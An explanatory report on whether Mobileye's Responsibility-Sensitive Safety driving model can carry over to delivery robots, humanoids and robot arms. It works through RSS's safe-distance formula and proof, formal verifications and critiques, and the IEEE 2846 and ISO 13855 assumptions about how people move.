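# Formal driving-safety rules applied to mobile robots and robot arms

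## What a formal safety model for driving is, and why robot makers want one

A formal behavioral safety model is a set of mathematical rules for how a machine must move around people and other machines to avoid causing a collision. In 2017, researchers at Mobileye, a maker of driver-assistance and self-driving technology, published the best-known model for self-driving cars, Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS). Companies now build robots that work in the same rooms as people, and Mobileye has proposed RSS as a foundation for making such robots safe.

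Suppose a delivery robot is rolling down a hospital corridor at walking pace when a person steps out of a side door two metres ahead. To make the robot careful, an engineer has to specify how fast it may pass a doorway it cannot see into, how much room it must leave, how hard it must brake, and whether it may assume that the person will keep walking. If the robot stops and the person walks into it while reading a phone, someone also has to decide whether the robot behaved properly.

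Robots and pedestrians already meet on a large scale. According to The Robot Report, Starship Technologies has made more than 9 million deliveries and has a fleet of over 2,700 robots that travel on streets and sidewalks. Each maker can decide for itself what counts as careful behavior. Tangermann (2026) reports in *Scientists Create New Humanoid Robot That Flinches in Fear* that the latest humanoid from Agility Robotics drops to its knees when a person comes around the corner. That behavior is one company's choice for one machine, whereas a formal model would state the requirement in a form that a regulator, a customer or a rival company could check on any machine.

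### Turning "careful" into a rule

*On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, 2017) starts from tort law, the law of civil wrongs. Under its duty of care, a person must take "reasonable care" when doing things that could harm others. Courts decide case by case what counts as reasonable, and the answer changes with social norms. RSS expresses one interpretation of this duty in mathematics.

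The interpretation cannot require perfect safety. The three researchers define an action as absolutely safe if no accident can follow from it at any later time, and they point out that a car in traffic cannot meet that standard. A car surrounded by others on a busy highway cannot stop one of them from driving into it, and a car forbidden to enter such situations would have to stay parked. Similarly, the robot in the corridor cannot stop a determined person from running into it.

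Human drivers cope with traffic because they make reasonable assumptions about the worst that others will do. RSS expresses those assumptions as numbers and uses them to define a safe distance, a dangerous situation and a proper response. The safe distance is the smallest gap from which a car can still avoid a collision if everyone stays within the assumed limits. A situation is dangerous when the gap is smaller than that. The proper response is the set of limits on acceleration and braking that the car must obey until the danger has passed. A car that follows the rule can still be in an accident, but it should never cause one. If all road users followed the rule and the assumptions held, there would be no accidents.

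Five common-sense rules lie behind the mathematics:

- Do not hit someone from behind.
- Do not cut in recklessly.
- Right of way is given, not taken.
- Be careful where visibility is limited.
- Avoid an accident if you can do so without causing another.

Some of these rules also suit a corridor, especially the fourth. Others assume a road. "Behind" and "cutting in" have a clear meaning where traffic keeps to lanes and moves in a known direction, but people in a corridor don't move that way. Even the last rule is illustrated with a road in Mobileye's own example, where a car must swerve into the next lane to avoid a sudden obstacle, regardless of lane markings, as long as it hits nobody there.

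Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues set three goals for any such interpretation, and these goals transfer to robots more easily than the rules do. The interpretation should be sound, meaning that it agrees with how people understand the duty of care. It should be useful, so that the car drives with some agility and does not block traffic. It should also be efficiently verifiable, so that engineers can prove that a given car obeys it without tracing every small action to consequences far in the future. These goals can conflict. Defining a careful lane change as one that never makes another driver adjust would be valid, but the car would hold up everyone behind it. Similarly, a rule that the delivery robot must stand still whenever it sees a person is easy to verify but would strand the robot in any busy hospital.

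RSS supplies the rule but not final values for its parameters, such as how hard the car in front might brake. A low value lets cars follow closely, but the guarantee fails if the driver ahead brakes harder. A very high value forces the car to treat all traffic ahead as if it were standing still. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues want regulators to help settle such values. IEEE 2846, a standard from the engineering association IEEE, addresses this part of the problem by listing the assumptions about other road users that any rule of this kind must consider. It shares some history with RSS through Jack Weast, an engineer at Intel and Mobileye who chaired the IEEE project. Mobileye described the project as an effort to adopt a formal technical standard, when its title still included "A Formal Model" for vehicle decision making.

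### Policies, mobile robots and manipulators

A policy is the part of a controller that chooses the next action based on the current state. In a self-driving car, it comes between sensing and acting, and makes choices such as whether to change lanes or overtake the car ahead. A common kind of policy gives each action *a* in each state *s* a score *Q*(*s*, *a*) for its long-term quality, then takes the action with the highest score.

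A learned policy is a controller that turns sensor readings, and often a spoken or written instruction, into robot motion. Engineers train it from data instead of programming each decision by hand. The humanoid from Mentee Robotics, which Mobileye bought in 2026, uses this approach. According to the January 6 announcement of the deal (Mobileye, 2026), Mentee combines foundation models, which are large networks trained on broad data, with motion models trained by reinforcement learning, or trial and reward. The training takes place entirely in simulation, and the company wants the robot to learn new tasks from a few human demonstrations.

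A mobile robot moves its whole body around on wheels or legs, as the delivery robot does. A manipulator is a robot arm that grips and moves objects, often from a fixed base. Some machines, including humanoids, are both. *Workspace monitoring and planning for safe mobile manipulation* (Frese, Zube and Frey, 2020) describes a prototype mobile manipulator for manufacturing that monitors its surroundings with several depth sensors, predicts how obstacles will move, and replans, slows or stops when a person gets in the way.

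The distinction affects what a safety rule can require. For a delivery robot, touching a pedestrian is a failure, as a collision is for a car. An arm that hands over a tool or steadies a patient may have to touch the person to do its job, and a rule that only keeps bodies apart would forbid the task. A designer also can't simply apply a rule for arms to mobile robots. *FRESHR-GSI* (2025), a proposal for measuring the safety of mobile robots among several people, notes that few existing safety models address mobile robots in shared, changing spaces, and that models made for industrial manipulators often fall short there.

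### Nominal and functional safety

A robot can hurt someone because a part failed, or because it did exactly what it was programmed to do. Engineers treat these as separate problems.

Functional safety covers hazards caused by hardware faults or software bugs, and it has mature standards. In the car industry, ISO 26262 grades components by safety integrity level, sets targets for how often they may fail, and prescribes how engineers specify and test the software. Nominal safety is about whether the machine chooses safe actions when all of its equipment works as intended. The delivery robot has a functional failure if its brake fails, and a nominal failure if it takes a blind corner at full speed while its brakes, sensors and computer are all working.

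Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues note that even the most functionally safe vehicle can crash if its decision logic is bad. No standard covered the safety of those decisions when they wrote, so they proposed RSS to fill the gap. They treat sensing errors separately, because engineers can check a perception system offline against recorded data and add redundant sensors. Decisions are harder to check against recorded data because other people react to what the car does.

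The obvious alternative to a formal rule is to test the machine for long enough. The case against testing is statistical. The paper takes the rate of fatal accidents for human drivers as one per million hours and supposes that society will want machines to be a thousand times safer, at one per billion hours. Suppose that a car has a probability *p* of a fatal accident in each hour and that testers run it for 1/*p* hours. The chance that they see no accident at all is

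(1 − *p*)^(1/*p*) ≥ e^(−2) ≈ 0.135,

and for small *p* it is nearer to e^(−1), or 37 percent. An inadequate car would therefore pass with a clean record more than one time in three. Tripling the test brings that down to about 5 percent, so the objection is really one of cost. At 30 miles per hour a billion hours comes to 30 billion miles, and the researchers argue that any change to the planning software sends the count back to zero.

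Starship's 2,700 robots, running day and night, would need about 42 years to log a billion hours, but only a little over two weeks to log a million. The strength of the argument therefore depends on how strict the target is, and a light, slow delivery robot may deserve a different target from a car. The point about software changes is harder to answer, and it matters more for robots than for cars, because a robot's policy changes each time it learns a new task from a handful of demonstrations. *Towards the Safety of Human-in-the-Loop Robotics* (Eder, 2014) describes a "considerable gap" between the safety assurance then available and what robots that learn tasks on the fly would need.

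Simulation helps only partly. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues argue that a simulator that predicts accidents well for one policy may fail for the next, because the new policy may do something odd that confuses people in a way nobody modeled. Mobileye's chief executive, Amnon Shashua, told investors in the company's *Fourth Quarter and Full Year 2025 Earnings Conference Call* that it can now run a billion hours of simulated driving overnight. Mobileye uses those hours to train its driving policy. By the 2017 argument, which Shashua co-wrote, those hours alone could not establish that the policy is safe.

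A formal model such as RSS appeals to robot makers mainly because it does not depend on how engineers build the policy. The rule can stay fixed while the policy changes, and a separate layer of software can enforce the rule. Mobileye describes such a division in its cars in *Prof. Amnon Shashua at CES 2026* (2026), a summary of his talk at the Las Vegas electronics show. A large vision-language model interprets the scene and advises the planner, while safety-critical control stays in a faster system under "formal safety layers". On the investor call, Shashua gave the example of a policeman who signals that the road is closed. The safety layer keeps the car from hitting him, and the slower model works out that the car should wait or take another route.

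Humanoid makers have begun to talk in similar terms. In Robotics & Automation News' *Interview with Generative Bionics CEO* (2026), Daniele Pucci, who heads the humanoid company Generative Bionics, distinguished a machine that is clever on average from one that is safe in the worst case. Testing mostly measures average behavior, whereas a rule with a proof covers the worst case as long as its assumptions hold.

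### Who proposes to carry the driving rule over

Several companies promise robots that are safe around people, but they mean different things by "safe". Embodied AI, a Swiss company, relies on mechanical design. Its wheeled humanoid, AIR, has its motors in the torso and moves its light arms by tendons, so the arms yield on contact. Embodied AI (2026) says the robot's safety comes from this construction, "not from software holding it back". Light arms make a blow milder, but they do not determine who should give way in a corridor or what happens when the hand holds something sharp.

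Halos for Robotics, which the chipmaker Nvidia launched in June 2026, extends a safety platform built for self-driving vehicles to industrial robots, humanoids and mobile robots. Nvidia argues that safety methods designed for structured spaces are no longer enough once robots work outside cages. It lists development processes, development tools and functional safety standards as common to cars and robots, although robots use IEC 61508 and ISO 13849, the industrial counterparts of the car standard ISO 26262. The hardware includes a safety processor with its own power and clock, isolated from the main computer, and circuits that monitor for faults. Agility is building the platform into the system that its humanoid, Digit, uses to detect people.

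Nearly all of this is functional safety. One component, a reference design in which cameras around the worksite feed safety software that adjusts what the robots do, deals more directly with the robots' behavior. But even when a certified computer reliably detects a person, the robot still needs a rule for what it must do next, and Nvidia's list of what carries over from cars does not include one.

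Mobileye has offered the behavioral rule itself. Its January announcement gave the price of Mentee as $900 million, with customer trials expected in 2026 and series production targeted for 2028. Mobileye argued that humanoids near people need verifiable safety that goes beyond reacting to an imminent collision. It presented RSS, redundant system design and mathematical methods for deciding under uncertainty as a foundation for "defining, verifying, and enforcing safe behavior" in humanoids. The announcement does not specify a safe distance for a humanoid, a proper response or any assumptions about the people nearby. It is a statement of intent from a company with a product to promote, and Shashua, who co-wrote the RSS paper, also co-founded Mentee.

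Mobileye has not given details of the rule in later statements. On the investor call that January, Shashua said cars and robots overlap in computer vision, control, vision-language models and the transfer of skills from simulation to reality. He did not include RSS in that list. The purchase closed in early February, according to Mobileye's *Second Quarter 2026 Earnings Conference Call* (2026). In July, Shashua said he would step down as chief executive once the company found a successor, and would turn to longer-term technology, particularly humanoids, according to CNA's *Mobileye founder's decision to step down as CEO, weak forecast hit shares*.

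On September 7, Mobileye (2026) published an overview of its work on cars and humanoids under the heading of "physical AI". The overview calls RSS foundational "for automotive applications". It describes humanoid hands that yield when pushed and can sense force, and it mentions building the robot to interact safely with people. But it gives no robot version of RSS, which Mobileye has published in full only for cars. The overview claims less than the January announcement did, though the wording may reflect only caution. A limited search of research papers, company pages and news found no later robot version from Mobileye, Mentee or anyone else.

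## How the driving rule works and why its proof holds

RSS turns each of its five common-sense rules into a condition that a computer can check from positions, speeds and a few fixed limits.

| Common-sense rule | Its form in RSS |
|---|---|
| Do not hit someone from behind | A safe distance along the lane, and a duty to brake when the gap is too short |
| Do not cut in recklessly | A safe distance sideways, and a duty to stop drifting toward the other car |
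| Right of way is given, not taken | A priority for each route, and a duty to brake for a car already in the way |
| Be careful where visibility is limited | Limits on what a hidden road user might be doing, and a duty to allow for anything within them |
| Avoid an accident if you can do so without causing another | A duty to brake or swerve when another driver fails to respond |

In the simplest case, cars follow one another in a single lane and never roll backward. The rest of the model repeats this pattern.

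### The safe distance behind another car

A rear car must leave enough room to stop even if the car in front suddenly brakes hard. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues calculate that room from a worst case in which the front car brakes as hard as the rule allows for. The rear car accelerates as hard as it can during the response time, then brakes only at a guaranteed minimum rate. The gap is safe if the cars still do not touch.

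Let *v* be the speed of the rear car, *w* the speed of the front car and *ρ* the response time. Let *a* be the rear car's greatest acceleration, *b* its guaranteed braking, and *B* the hardest braking assumed of the front car. A car that brakes steadily at rate *b* from speed *v* needs *v*/*b* seconds to stop and averages half its starting speed, so it covers *v*²/(2*b*). The distances follow:

- During the response time the rear car covers *vρ* + ½*aρ*², and its speed rises to *v* + *aρ*.
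- It then brakes to a stop over (*v* + *aρ*)²/(2*b*).
- The front car stops over *w*²/(2*B*).

The smallest safe gap is the rear car's total distance minus the front car's:

*d* = *vρ* + ½*aρ*² + (*v* + *aρ*)²/(2*b*) − *w*²/(2*B*),

or zero if the result is negative.

Comparing the stopping points is enough because the gap between the cars is smallest either at the start or at the end. If the front car starts out faster, the gap grows at first. Once the speeds are equal, the front car becomes the slower one because it brakes harder, and the gap shrinks until both cars have stopped.

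This argument needs *B* to be larger than *b*. Suppose instead that the rear car is moving at 20 m/s and brakes at 10 m/s², while the front car is moving at 10 m/s and brakes at 1 m/s². With no response time, the rear car stops in 20 metres and the front car in 50, so the formula gives a safe gap of zero. But if the rear car starts right behind the front one, it will hit it at once, because it is moving 10 m/s faster.

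In a typical example, two cars are travelling at 20 m/s (72 km/h), one behind the other. The rear car accelerates at 2 m/s² during its 0.5-second response time, then brakes at 4 m/s², while the front car brakes at 8 m/s². The rear car covers 10.25 metres during the response time and reaches 21 m/s, then needs another 55.1 metres to stop, for a total of 65.4 metres. The front car stops in 25 metres, so the safe distance is the difference, about 40.4 metres, or about two seconds of travel. If the front car could stop instantly, its stopping distance would be zero and the safe distance would rise to about 65.4 metres.

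These two figures show how setting the parameters involves a tradeoff between soundness and usefulness, two of the three aims that Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues set for RSS. The third, efficient verification, depends more on the rule's form than on its parameter values.

If the front car in the example brakes at 10 m/s² instead of the assumed 8, it stops in 20 metres. A rear car that followed at 40.4 metres and did no more than the rule requires could hit it at about 6 m/s. A gap of 65.4 metres would prevent that collision, but a busy road would carry far less traffic if cars kept that far apart.

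The safe distance also depends on response time. In *Modeling and Analysing Cyber-Physical Systems in HOL-CSP*, Crisafulli, Taha and Wolff calculated safe distances for a human driver who takes one second to respond and an automated system that takes 0.03 seconds. At 50 km/h, with their braking and acceleration values, the human needs 33 metres and the automated system needs 9. A rule with the same level of caution can therefore let a machine follow much more closely, provided the machine actually responds that quickly.

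### The proper response and the induction

A dangerous period begins when the gap between two cars falls below the safe distance. In RSS, this moment is the danger threshold time. Colliding cars have no gap, so every collision happens during a dangerous period, after its danger threshold time.

The proper response starts at that time. During the response time, the rear car may do anything except accelerate faster than *a*. After that, it must brake at *b* or harder until the gap is safe again. If it stops while the gap is still too short, it must not start again. The front car's only obligation is not to brake harder than *B*.

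In the example, if the front car brakes at its limit just as the gap reaches 40.4 metres, the rear car begins to brake half a second later, when the gap is 39.1 metres. Counting from when the front car brakes, the front car stops after 2.5 seconds and the rear car after 5.75 seconds, with their bumpers about to touch. If either car's behavior is less extreme than in this worst case, some gap remains.

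The proof that the rear car never hits the front car is an induction, which means that it establishes a safe starting point and then shows that each safe moment leads to another:

1. The rear car may start driving only when the gap is safe, so the first moment of driving is safe.
2. From any safe moment, either the gap stays safe forever or it becomes too short at some danger threshold time. If it stays safe, there can be no collision.
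3. At the danger threshold time, the gap has only just reached the safe distance. That distance is, by definition, enough for the proper response to keep the cars apart until the rear car halts.
4. The dangerous period ends when the gap recovers or the rear car halts. If the gap recovers, that is the next safe moment. If the car halts, it waits, and the next safe moment is when it may start again.
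5. The argument then repeats from step 2.

This structure makes the rule efficient to verify, because it is enough to check that the car obeys the limit for its current speed and gap at each moment.

### Cars side by side, and several cars at once

On a road with several lanes, a car can move into a gap from the side, so RSS also defines a safe lateral distance, measured across the road. Suppose two neighboring cars accelerate toward each other at the greatest allowed sideways rate during the response time, and each then brakes sideways at a guaranteed minimum rate until it stops drifting. The lateral distance is safe if the cars would still be separated by a small margin, which allows for the slight wobble of any real car.

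A collision requires both the distance along the road and the sideways distance to be unsafe. Two cars side by side have no gap along the road but are safe while each keeps to its own lane, and a car directly behind another has no sideways gap but is safe while it keeps its following distance. The danger threshold time is the moment when both distances become too short, and the response depends on which of them was safe until then. Cars that were side by side must stop moving toward each other, whereas if one was behind the other, the rear car must brake.

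Under RSS, a driver who did not respond properly is responsible for a collision. This includes a driver who recklessly swerves in just ahead of another car, because that driver failed to stop the sideways movement.

Where routes cross, RSS gives one of them priority. A car without priority must normally be able to stop before it enters the other route. If a car is already stuck in the junction when its light turns red, the driver with the green light must brake for it when there is enough distance, because RSS does not let drivers take right of way that others have not given them.

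RSS checks a car against each of its neighbors separately, which Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues call a "star-shape" calculation, with the car at the center. In the single-lane case, every check gives an upper limit on the car's acceleration, so the limits don't conflict. If one neighbor allows acceleration of 2 m/s² and another requires braking at 4 m/s², braking at 4 m/s² satisfies both. Sideways limits don't conflict either, since a car with neighbors on both sides can satisfy them by not moving sideways.

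A small change to the definitions could remove this property. Suppose RSS also required a front car to speed up when another car approached fast from behind. A car with a fast follower and a braking car ahead would then have to accelerate and brake at the same time. To resolve such conflicts, the planner would have to consider all the vehicles together, which would take much more computation. The induction above would also no longer work, because it treats one pair of cars at a time.

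### When another driver misbehaves or is out of sight

The basic response does not protect a car from a neighbor who keeps drifting into its lane, so RSS adds a duty to take evasive action. The planner makes a deliberately simple prediction of the other car's path, assuming that it will keep its present acceleration, or come to a stop if it is slowing. The planner then looks for a manoeuvre that avoids this path and leaves the car out of danger.

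The manoeuvre must not create a second accident. Its first movement must respect the limits set by every other neighbor, and the car may never brake harder than *B*, because the driver behind relies on that limit. If a manoeuvre meets these conditions, the car must take it. The original proof still holds because the car keeps to its basic duties throughout. However, the rule does not guarantee that the car will avoid the misbehaving driver, since the prediction may be wrong or no permitted manoeuvre may exist.

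Drivers also cannot respond to what they cannot see. RSS assumes the worst case about hidden areas but excludes two kinds of situation as unreasonable. Without these exclusions, a car would have to assume that every hidden spot contains a vehicle that could be moving at any speed. It could then never turn out of a side road next to a building, because a distant hidden vehicle could always be fast enough to hit it.

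RSS lets a car assume that a hidden road user is moving no faster than a set limit, which depends on the place and who has priority. A car at a side road can then creep forward slowly enough to be safe from any vehicle within that limit. Cars that others cannot see must also keep to these limits. By the same reasoning, a car may assume that a child hidden behind a parked car will not dash out in front of it. How cautious the rule is therefore depends heavily on the limits set for each place.

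The other kind of excluded situation could arise only if somebody had already broken the rules. Suppose a car is following another on a highway at 30 m/s, and a stationary car might be hidden just beyond the one in front. To be sure of stopping in time, a follower that can brake at 10 m/s² would need a gap of 45 metres, and drivers often keep much less. RSS lets the follower assume that the car in front is keeping its own safe distance and would brake for an obstacle.

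That assumption can fail. If the car in front swerves away at the last moment, the follower may hit the stationary car. It is then unclear whom RSS should hold responsible, because the swerving driver broke the rules but was not in the collision. However, Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues prove that no collision can happen if all road users comply, even when some areas are hidden from view. In that case, any vehicle that blocks the view is itself responding properly to the vehicles on both sides of it.

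### What machine-checked proofs changed

A proof on paper can skip a step that looks obvious but isn't. A proof assistant is software that accepts a proof only if every step follows from the stated definitions and rules of logic. Three research groups have used such tools on parts of RSS.

Using the proof assistant Isabelle/HOL, Crisafulli and colleagues concluded that the central claim of RSS is true but that the original argument for it has substantial gaps. In their reconstruction, the argument infers that two cars never collide because the front car is ahead at the start and end of a short interval, but the cars' positions could cross and cross back in between. This criticism depends partly on their reconstruction, since the 2017 derivation of the safe distance also compares the cars' speeds along the way.

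They also object that the paper does not distinguish the response time from the controller's sampling interval. The response time is a design choice, but the proof should hold for any sufficiently short sampling interval.

Their repair uses a stronger condition than "no collision so far", which cannot support an induction because it also holds for a car doing 20 m/s one metre behind a stationary car, too close to stop in time. Crisafulli and colleagues prove that the gap always stays larger than the difference between the two braking distances, *v*²/(2*b*) − *w*²/(2*B*), or larger than zero if that difference is negative. In the example with both cars at 20 m/s, this limit is 25 metres. The gap may drop below the safe distance of 40.4 metres, but the proper response keeps it above the limit, which changes with the cars' speeds.

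The proof takes about 700 lines of code. Extending it to any number of cars in a lane took only about 100 more, which supports the original claim that this step is easy. The sideways rule was much harder to prove. Its proof needs 64 cases, mainly because a car can drift left or right but only drives forward along its lane.

The same researchers found that the safe distance can be shorter. The original formula uses the rear car's maximum acceleration during the response time, even though the controller has access to the car's actual acceleration. Using the actual value reduces the safe distance in the example from 40.4 metres to 35 for a rear car at constant speed. The controller can also ease off the accelerator early, which avoids switching back and forth between accelerating and braking.

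Strauss and Mitsch (2023), in *Slow Down, Move Over*, used KeYmaera X, a theorem prover for systems that combine a controller's discrete decisions with continuous motion. They proved the rule safe for cars in one lane, whether they drive in the same direction or toward each other. They also proved that the original safe distance is the smallest possible. If the cars start even slightly closer, some permitted sequence of accelerations ends in a collision. This is consistent with the 35-metre result, because the shorter distance applies only when the rear car accelerates less than the full acceleration Strauss and Mitsch allow during the response time.

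RSS permits a range of accelerations at each moment, but a controller must apply just one. In their case study, Strauss and Mitsch proved that a simple controller stays within the permitted range and that their translation of the model into Python preserves safety. The translation proof assumes exact arithmetic, although the computer's arithmetic is inexact.

Strauss and Mitsch also generated monitors that compare what a car does with what the model allows. In one simulated test, a faulty controller let the rear car accelerate one time step too long, and the car later crashed. The monitor raised an alarm at the moment of the violation, when the proper response could still have prevented the collision. They left the sideways rule to future work.

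A car that must pull over in an emergency could avoid collisions by obeying RSS and still be trapped in its lane. An extension called goal-aware RSS splits such a journey into steps and works backward from the goal. For example, a car that will brake at 4 m/s² from 20 m/s needs at least 50 metres of shoulder before its stopping point, so the preceding lane change must end at least that far back.

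*Formal Modelling of Safety Architecture for Responsibility-Aware Autonomous Vehicle via Event-B Refinement* (Kobayashi, Bondu and Ishikawa, 2024) models two of these steps, the change onto the shoulder and the final stop. It uses Event-B, a method that starts with a simple model and adds detail in stages, with a proof that each stage is consistent with the one before. The model includes a switch from an opaque AI controller to a simple verified one, and the researchers found out when that switch must happen by trying to prove the model safe. They had to complete all the proofs by hand because the tool's automatic provers were weak at real-number calculations.

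None of these projects checks all of RSS in a single proof that covers motion along and across the road, junctions and hidden areas. The proofs also depend on conditions that real traffic may not meet. Crisafulli and colleagues list perfect sensors, cars that carry out the chosen acceleration exactly, correct identification of every road user, drivers who all follow the same strategy, and cars that stay in their lanes. Kobayashi and colleagues also assume that the other cars keep a constant speed. The software has made the reasoning more reliable, but the assumptions still need to be supported by evidence from real traffic.

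### Criticism of the rule in traffic

In *eRSS-RAMP*, Lin, Javanmardi and colleagues (2024) argue that the RSS rules are too basic when drivers' intentions are uncertain, such as when merging onto a highway. They also say that RSS's worst-case distances can make a car overly cautious, and that the original RSS paper describes merging only in broad terms.

The last complaint is only partly fair, because Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues do define safe distances and proper responses for routes that meet. But their rules do not cover how two drivers negotiate a gap, for instance when one slows down to let the other in. Lin and colleagues add explicit conditions for a safe merge and let connected cars share their plans by radio. In their simulations, this cut the length of road needed for a merge by 53 percent and the time by 73.5 percent. Part of their proposal requires cars that can communicate,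 and in mixed traffic some cars may not be able to.

Mobileye's *Implementing the RSS Model on NHTSA Pre-Crash Scenarios* defends worst-case distances on the grounds that a rule based on them does not need to estimate what other road users intend, so a wrong guess about their intentions cannot break the guarantee. This is a strong safety argument, but it does not address the complaint about traffic flow. Other researchers have tried to reduce the caution without giving up the worst case. As described in the review by Lin and colleagues, Hassanin and colleagues replace the maximum acceleration with a value based on the car's recent acceleration, much as the 35-metre calculation does. Qi and colleagues instead add caution by having automated cars leave an extra gap to compensate for human errors.

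Another objection concerns how RSS assigns blame. Suppose a driver without priority pulls out, and a driver with priority has room to brake but does not. RSS may assign all the blame to the driver with priority, although many people would blame both. Mobileye raises this objection itself and replies that RSS will never clear the automated car it governs when people would blame that car. The car must brake for others even when it has priority, and must merge safely when it does not. This is a good reason to use the rule to design a careful car, but a weaker reason to use it in court, where a judge may have to divide the blame between two drivers.

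Mobileye applied the rule to 37 pre-crash situations classified by NHTSA, the US road-safety regulator, to show that the rule agrees with human judgment. These situations account for about 99.4 percent of light-vehicle crashes. However, Mobileye both developed the rule and interpreted the cases.

### What the proof relies on

The proof depends on lanes because they give "behind" and "beside" a fixed meaning. RSS converts a curved road into a straight strip and measures each car's position along and across it. A car that follows the edge of a widening lane therefore counts as driving straight. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues give separate definitions for pedestrians and for places without lanes, such as parking lots.

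The proof also requires that the rear car can brake at the guaranteed rate on the actual road surface and that the front car does not brake harder than the rule assumes. If either condition fails, the safe distance may be too short, even if the rear car follows every instruction.

Checking one neighbor at a time works because a car always responds relative to its own lane. Whichever neighbor caused the danger, the car slows down along the lane or stops drifting across it. If it had to move directly away from each threat instead, two threats on opposite sides would require it to move in opposite directions at once.

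Finally, the car must be able to end any dangerous period by stopping. A stationary car cannot run into anyone, and RSS normally places responsibility on a driver who hits it from behind. The induction therefore assumes that the car can safely stay stopped until the gap is large enough again. If stopping could hurt someone, step 4 of the proof would fail.

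## Choosing what the robot may assume about people

The RSS proof covers only road users who stay within the assumed limits, and RSS does not specify most of those limits. IEEE 2846-2022 lists the limits that the developer of a self-driving car must set. The IEEE group that wrote it has published no such list for robots, so a robot maker has to assemble one from driving standards, machinery standards and recordings of people moving.

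### The limits that IEEE 2846 requires

IEEE published the standard in April 2022. It applies to any "safety-related model", meaning any description of safe driving that depends on assumptions about other road users. RSS is one example, and the standard does not favor it over others.

A presentation on the near-final draft, IEEE (2022), explains how the working group arrived at its list of limits. The group began with common driving scenarios. For each kind of road user in each scenario, it went through properties of motion such as speed, braking and heading, and put a bound on those that affect safety. The draft had seven scenarios:

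| Scenario | Limits on a pedestrian include |
|---|---|
| Driving behind another road user | Hardest braking |
| Driving next to another road user | Highest sideways speed and acceleration, longest response time |
| Driving between two road users | For the one behind: highest acceleration, gentlest braking, longest response time |
| A pedestrian or cyclist crossing the road | Highest speed, fastest change of heading, longest response time |
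| Another road user coming the other way | Highest acceleration, gentlest braking |
| An intersection with everyone in view | Hardest and gentlest braking, fastest change of heading, longest response time |
| An intersection with hidden road users | Hardest braking, fastest change of heading, highest acceleration forward and sideways |

Several of these limits are RSS parameters under other names. The hardest braking in the first row is *B* in the safe-distance formula, and the limits on the road user behind are *a*, *b* and *ρ*. The draft used the same form for pedestrians, cyclists and vehicles, which explains odd entries such as a pedestrian's gentlest braking.

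Most of these scenarios closely resemble what a delivery robot encounters in a corridor, where it follows people, passes them, crosses their paths and approaches blind corners. They do not closely resemble what a robot arm encounters at a workbench, because none involves a person reaching across the machine, leaning over it or taking something from it.

Every limit in the draft is a symbol whose value the developer supplies. Regulators had set very few of these values when the group gave its presentation, which cites only two. A United Nations rule on automated lane keeping treats any braking demand above 5 m/s² as an emergency manoeuvre, and a German regulation lets an automated car assume that vehicles ahead brake at no more than 10 m/s². In the earlier example of two cars at 20 m/s, replacing the assumed 8 m/s² with the German figure raises the safe distance from 40.4 to 45.4 metres.

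The draft defines reasonably foreseeable behavior as behavior that is "technically possible and with a credible or measurable rate of occurrence". The behavior need not be lawful, and the scenarios include a pedestrian who crosses against the signal and a driver who ignores the right of way. But the definition gives no threshold, and whether a rate is measurable depends on how much data the developer has. If one pedestrian in 100,000 sprints into the road, a developer with recordings of 1,000 crossings will probably have no example of it, while a developer with recordings of ten million will have about 100.

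According to IEEE's working group page, the standard covers only road vehicles. It does not cover errors in perception or prediction, and it does not guarantee the safety of the whole system. A robot could assume the right walking speed and still hit someone because its camera placed the person half a metre too far away.

Guidance on the numbers came with IEEE 3321-2024, which IEEE published in April 2025. It covers three tasks:

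- Identify the scenarios and road users that matter where the vehicle will operate.
- Decide which assumptions apply, and update them as a situation develops.
- Choose values, then validate them by checking the safety model's output against performance targets.

This procedure would suit a robot better than the road scenarios do. A hospital could set one assumed walking speed for people in a ward at night and another for people in the corridor outside the emergency department. The robot could also change its assumptions about a hidden person once that person steps out of a doorway.

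An amendment, IEEE 2846a, adds scenarios and road users. Its official title is dated 2025, but IEEE began selling the approved draft in March 2026. In its status report from that spring (IEEE, 2026), the working group dates the publication to May and promises a formal reissue over the summer. The amendment still applies to road vehicles.

The same report invited proposals for new projects to a workshop in San Diego on July 30, 2026. No outcome had appeared on the IEEE group's website by late August. IEEE's catalogue lists no active projects for the group, but it may be out of date, since it names a different chair from the status report. There is no sign so far of a project on robots. The group's eight voting members include Waymo, Zoox and Nvidia, but not Mobileye.

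### Numbers for people near machines

Machinery engineers have long needed a figure for how fast a person can approach. ISO 13855 specifies how far from a dangerous machine they must place a light curtain, a laser scanner or another safeguard, so that the machine is safe before anyone reaches it. Drives and Controls' *Safety Standard EN ISO 13855 for the Positioning of Safeguards* (2025), a summary supplied by the safety-equipment maker Pilz, gives the main formula of the current edition as

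*S* = *K* × *T* + *D* + *Z*.

*S* is the separation distance and *K* is the approach speed, set at 1.6 m/s for walking and 2.0 m/s for arms. *T* is the time from detection until the machine is safe. *D* allows for how far a hand can get past the safeguard before triggering it, and *Z* covers extras such as measurement error. If the distance calculated at arm speed is above half a metre, the engineer may use the walking speed instead, but the result must not fall below half a metre. For a machine that takes 0.5 seconds to stop, *K* × *T* is 1 metre at arm speed and 0.8 metres at walking speed.

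The 2024 edition adds a term for machines that move. A robot that travels at 1 m/s, takes 0.2 seconds to respond and then brakes at 2 m/s² stops after 0.7 seconds and 0.45 metres. A person assumed to walk toward it at 1.6 m/s covers 1.12 metres in that time, which is most of the 1.57 metres needed between them before adding *D* and *Z*.

Other figures come from measurements. IEEE's *Literature Review on Kinematic Properties of Road Users* (2022) collects studies of how pedestrians, cyclists and vehicles move, and the presentation on the draft standard lists some of the review's pedestrian speeds. For human arms, Pereira and Althoff at the Technical University of Munich recorded people moving as fast as they could. *Overapproximative Human Arm Occupancy Prediction for Collision Avoidance* describes the experiment, and *A Cartesian-Space Method for Calculating Human Reachable Occupancy* builds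 simpler models from it.

| Behavior | Value | Source | Setting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walking | 1.6 m/s | Drives and Controls, on ISO 13855 | Design value for machinery |
| Walking | Average 1.5 m/s in one study, maximum 1.8 m/s in another | IEEE | Laboratory |
| Walking | Averages of 1.5 and 1.93 m/s | IEEE | Crosswalks at intersections |
| Running or jogging | Maximum 4.0 m/s | IEEE | Laboratory |
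| Crossing outside the rules | Average 1.8 m/s, maximum 4.6 m/s | IEEE | Jaywalkers at an intersection |
| Arm speed | 2.0 m/s | Drives and Controls, on ISO 13855 | Design value for machinery |
| Elbow acceleration | 676 rad/s² bending, 524 rad/s² straightening | Pereira and Althoff | 38 adults punching and sweeping at full speed |
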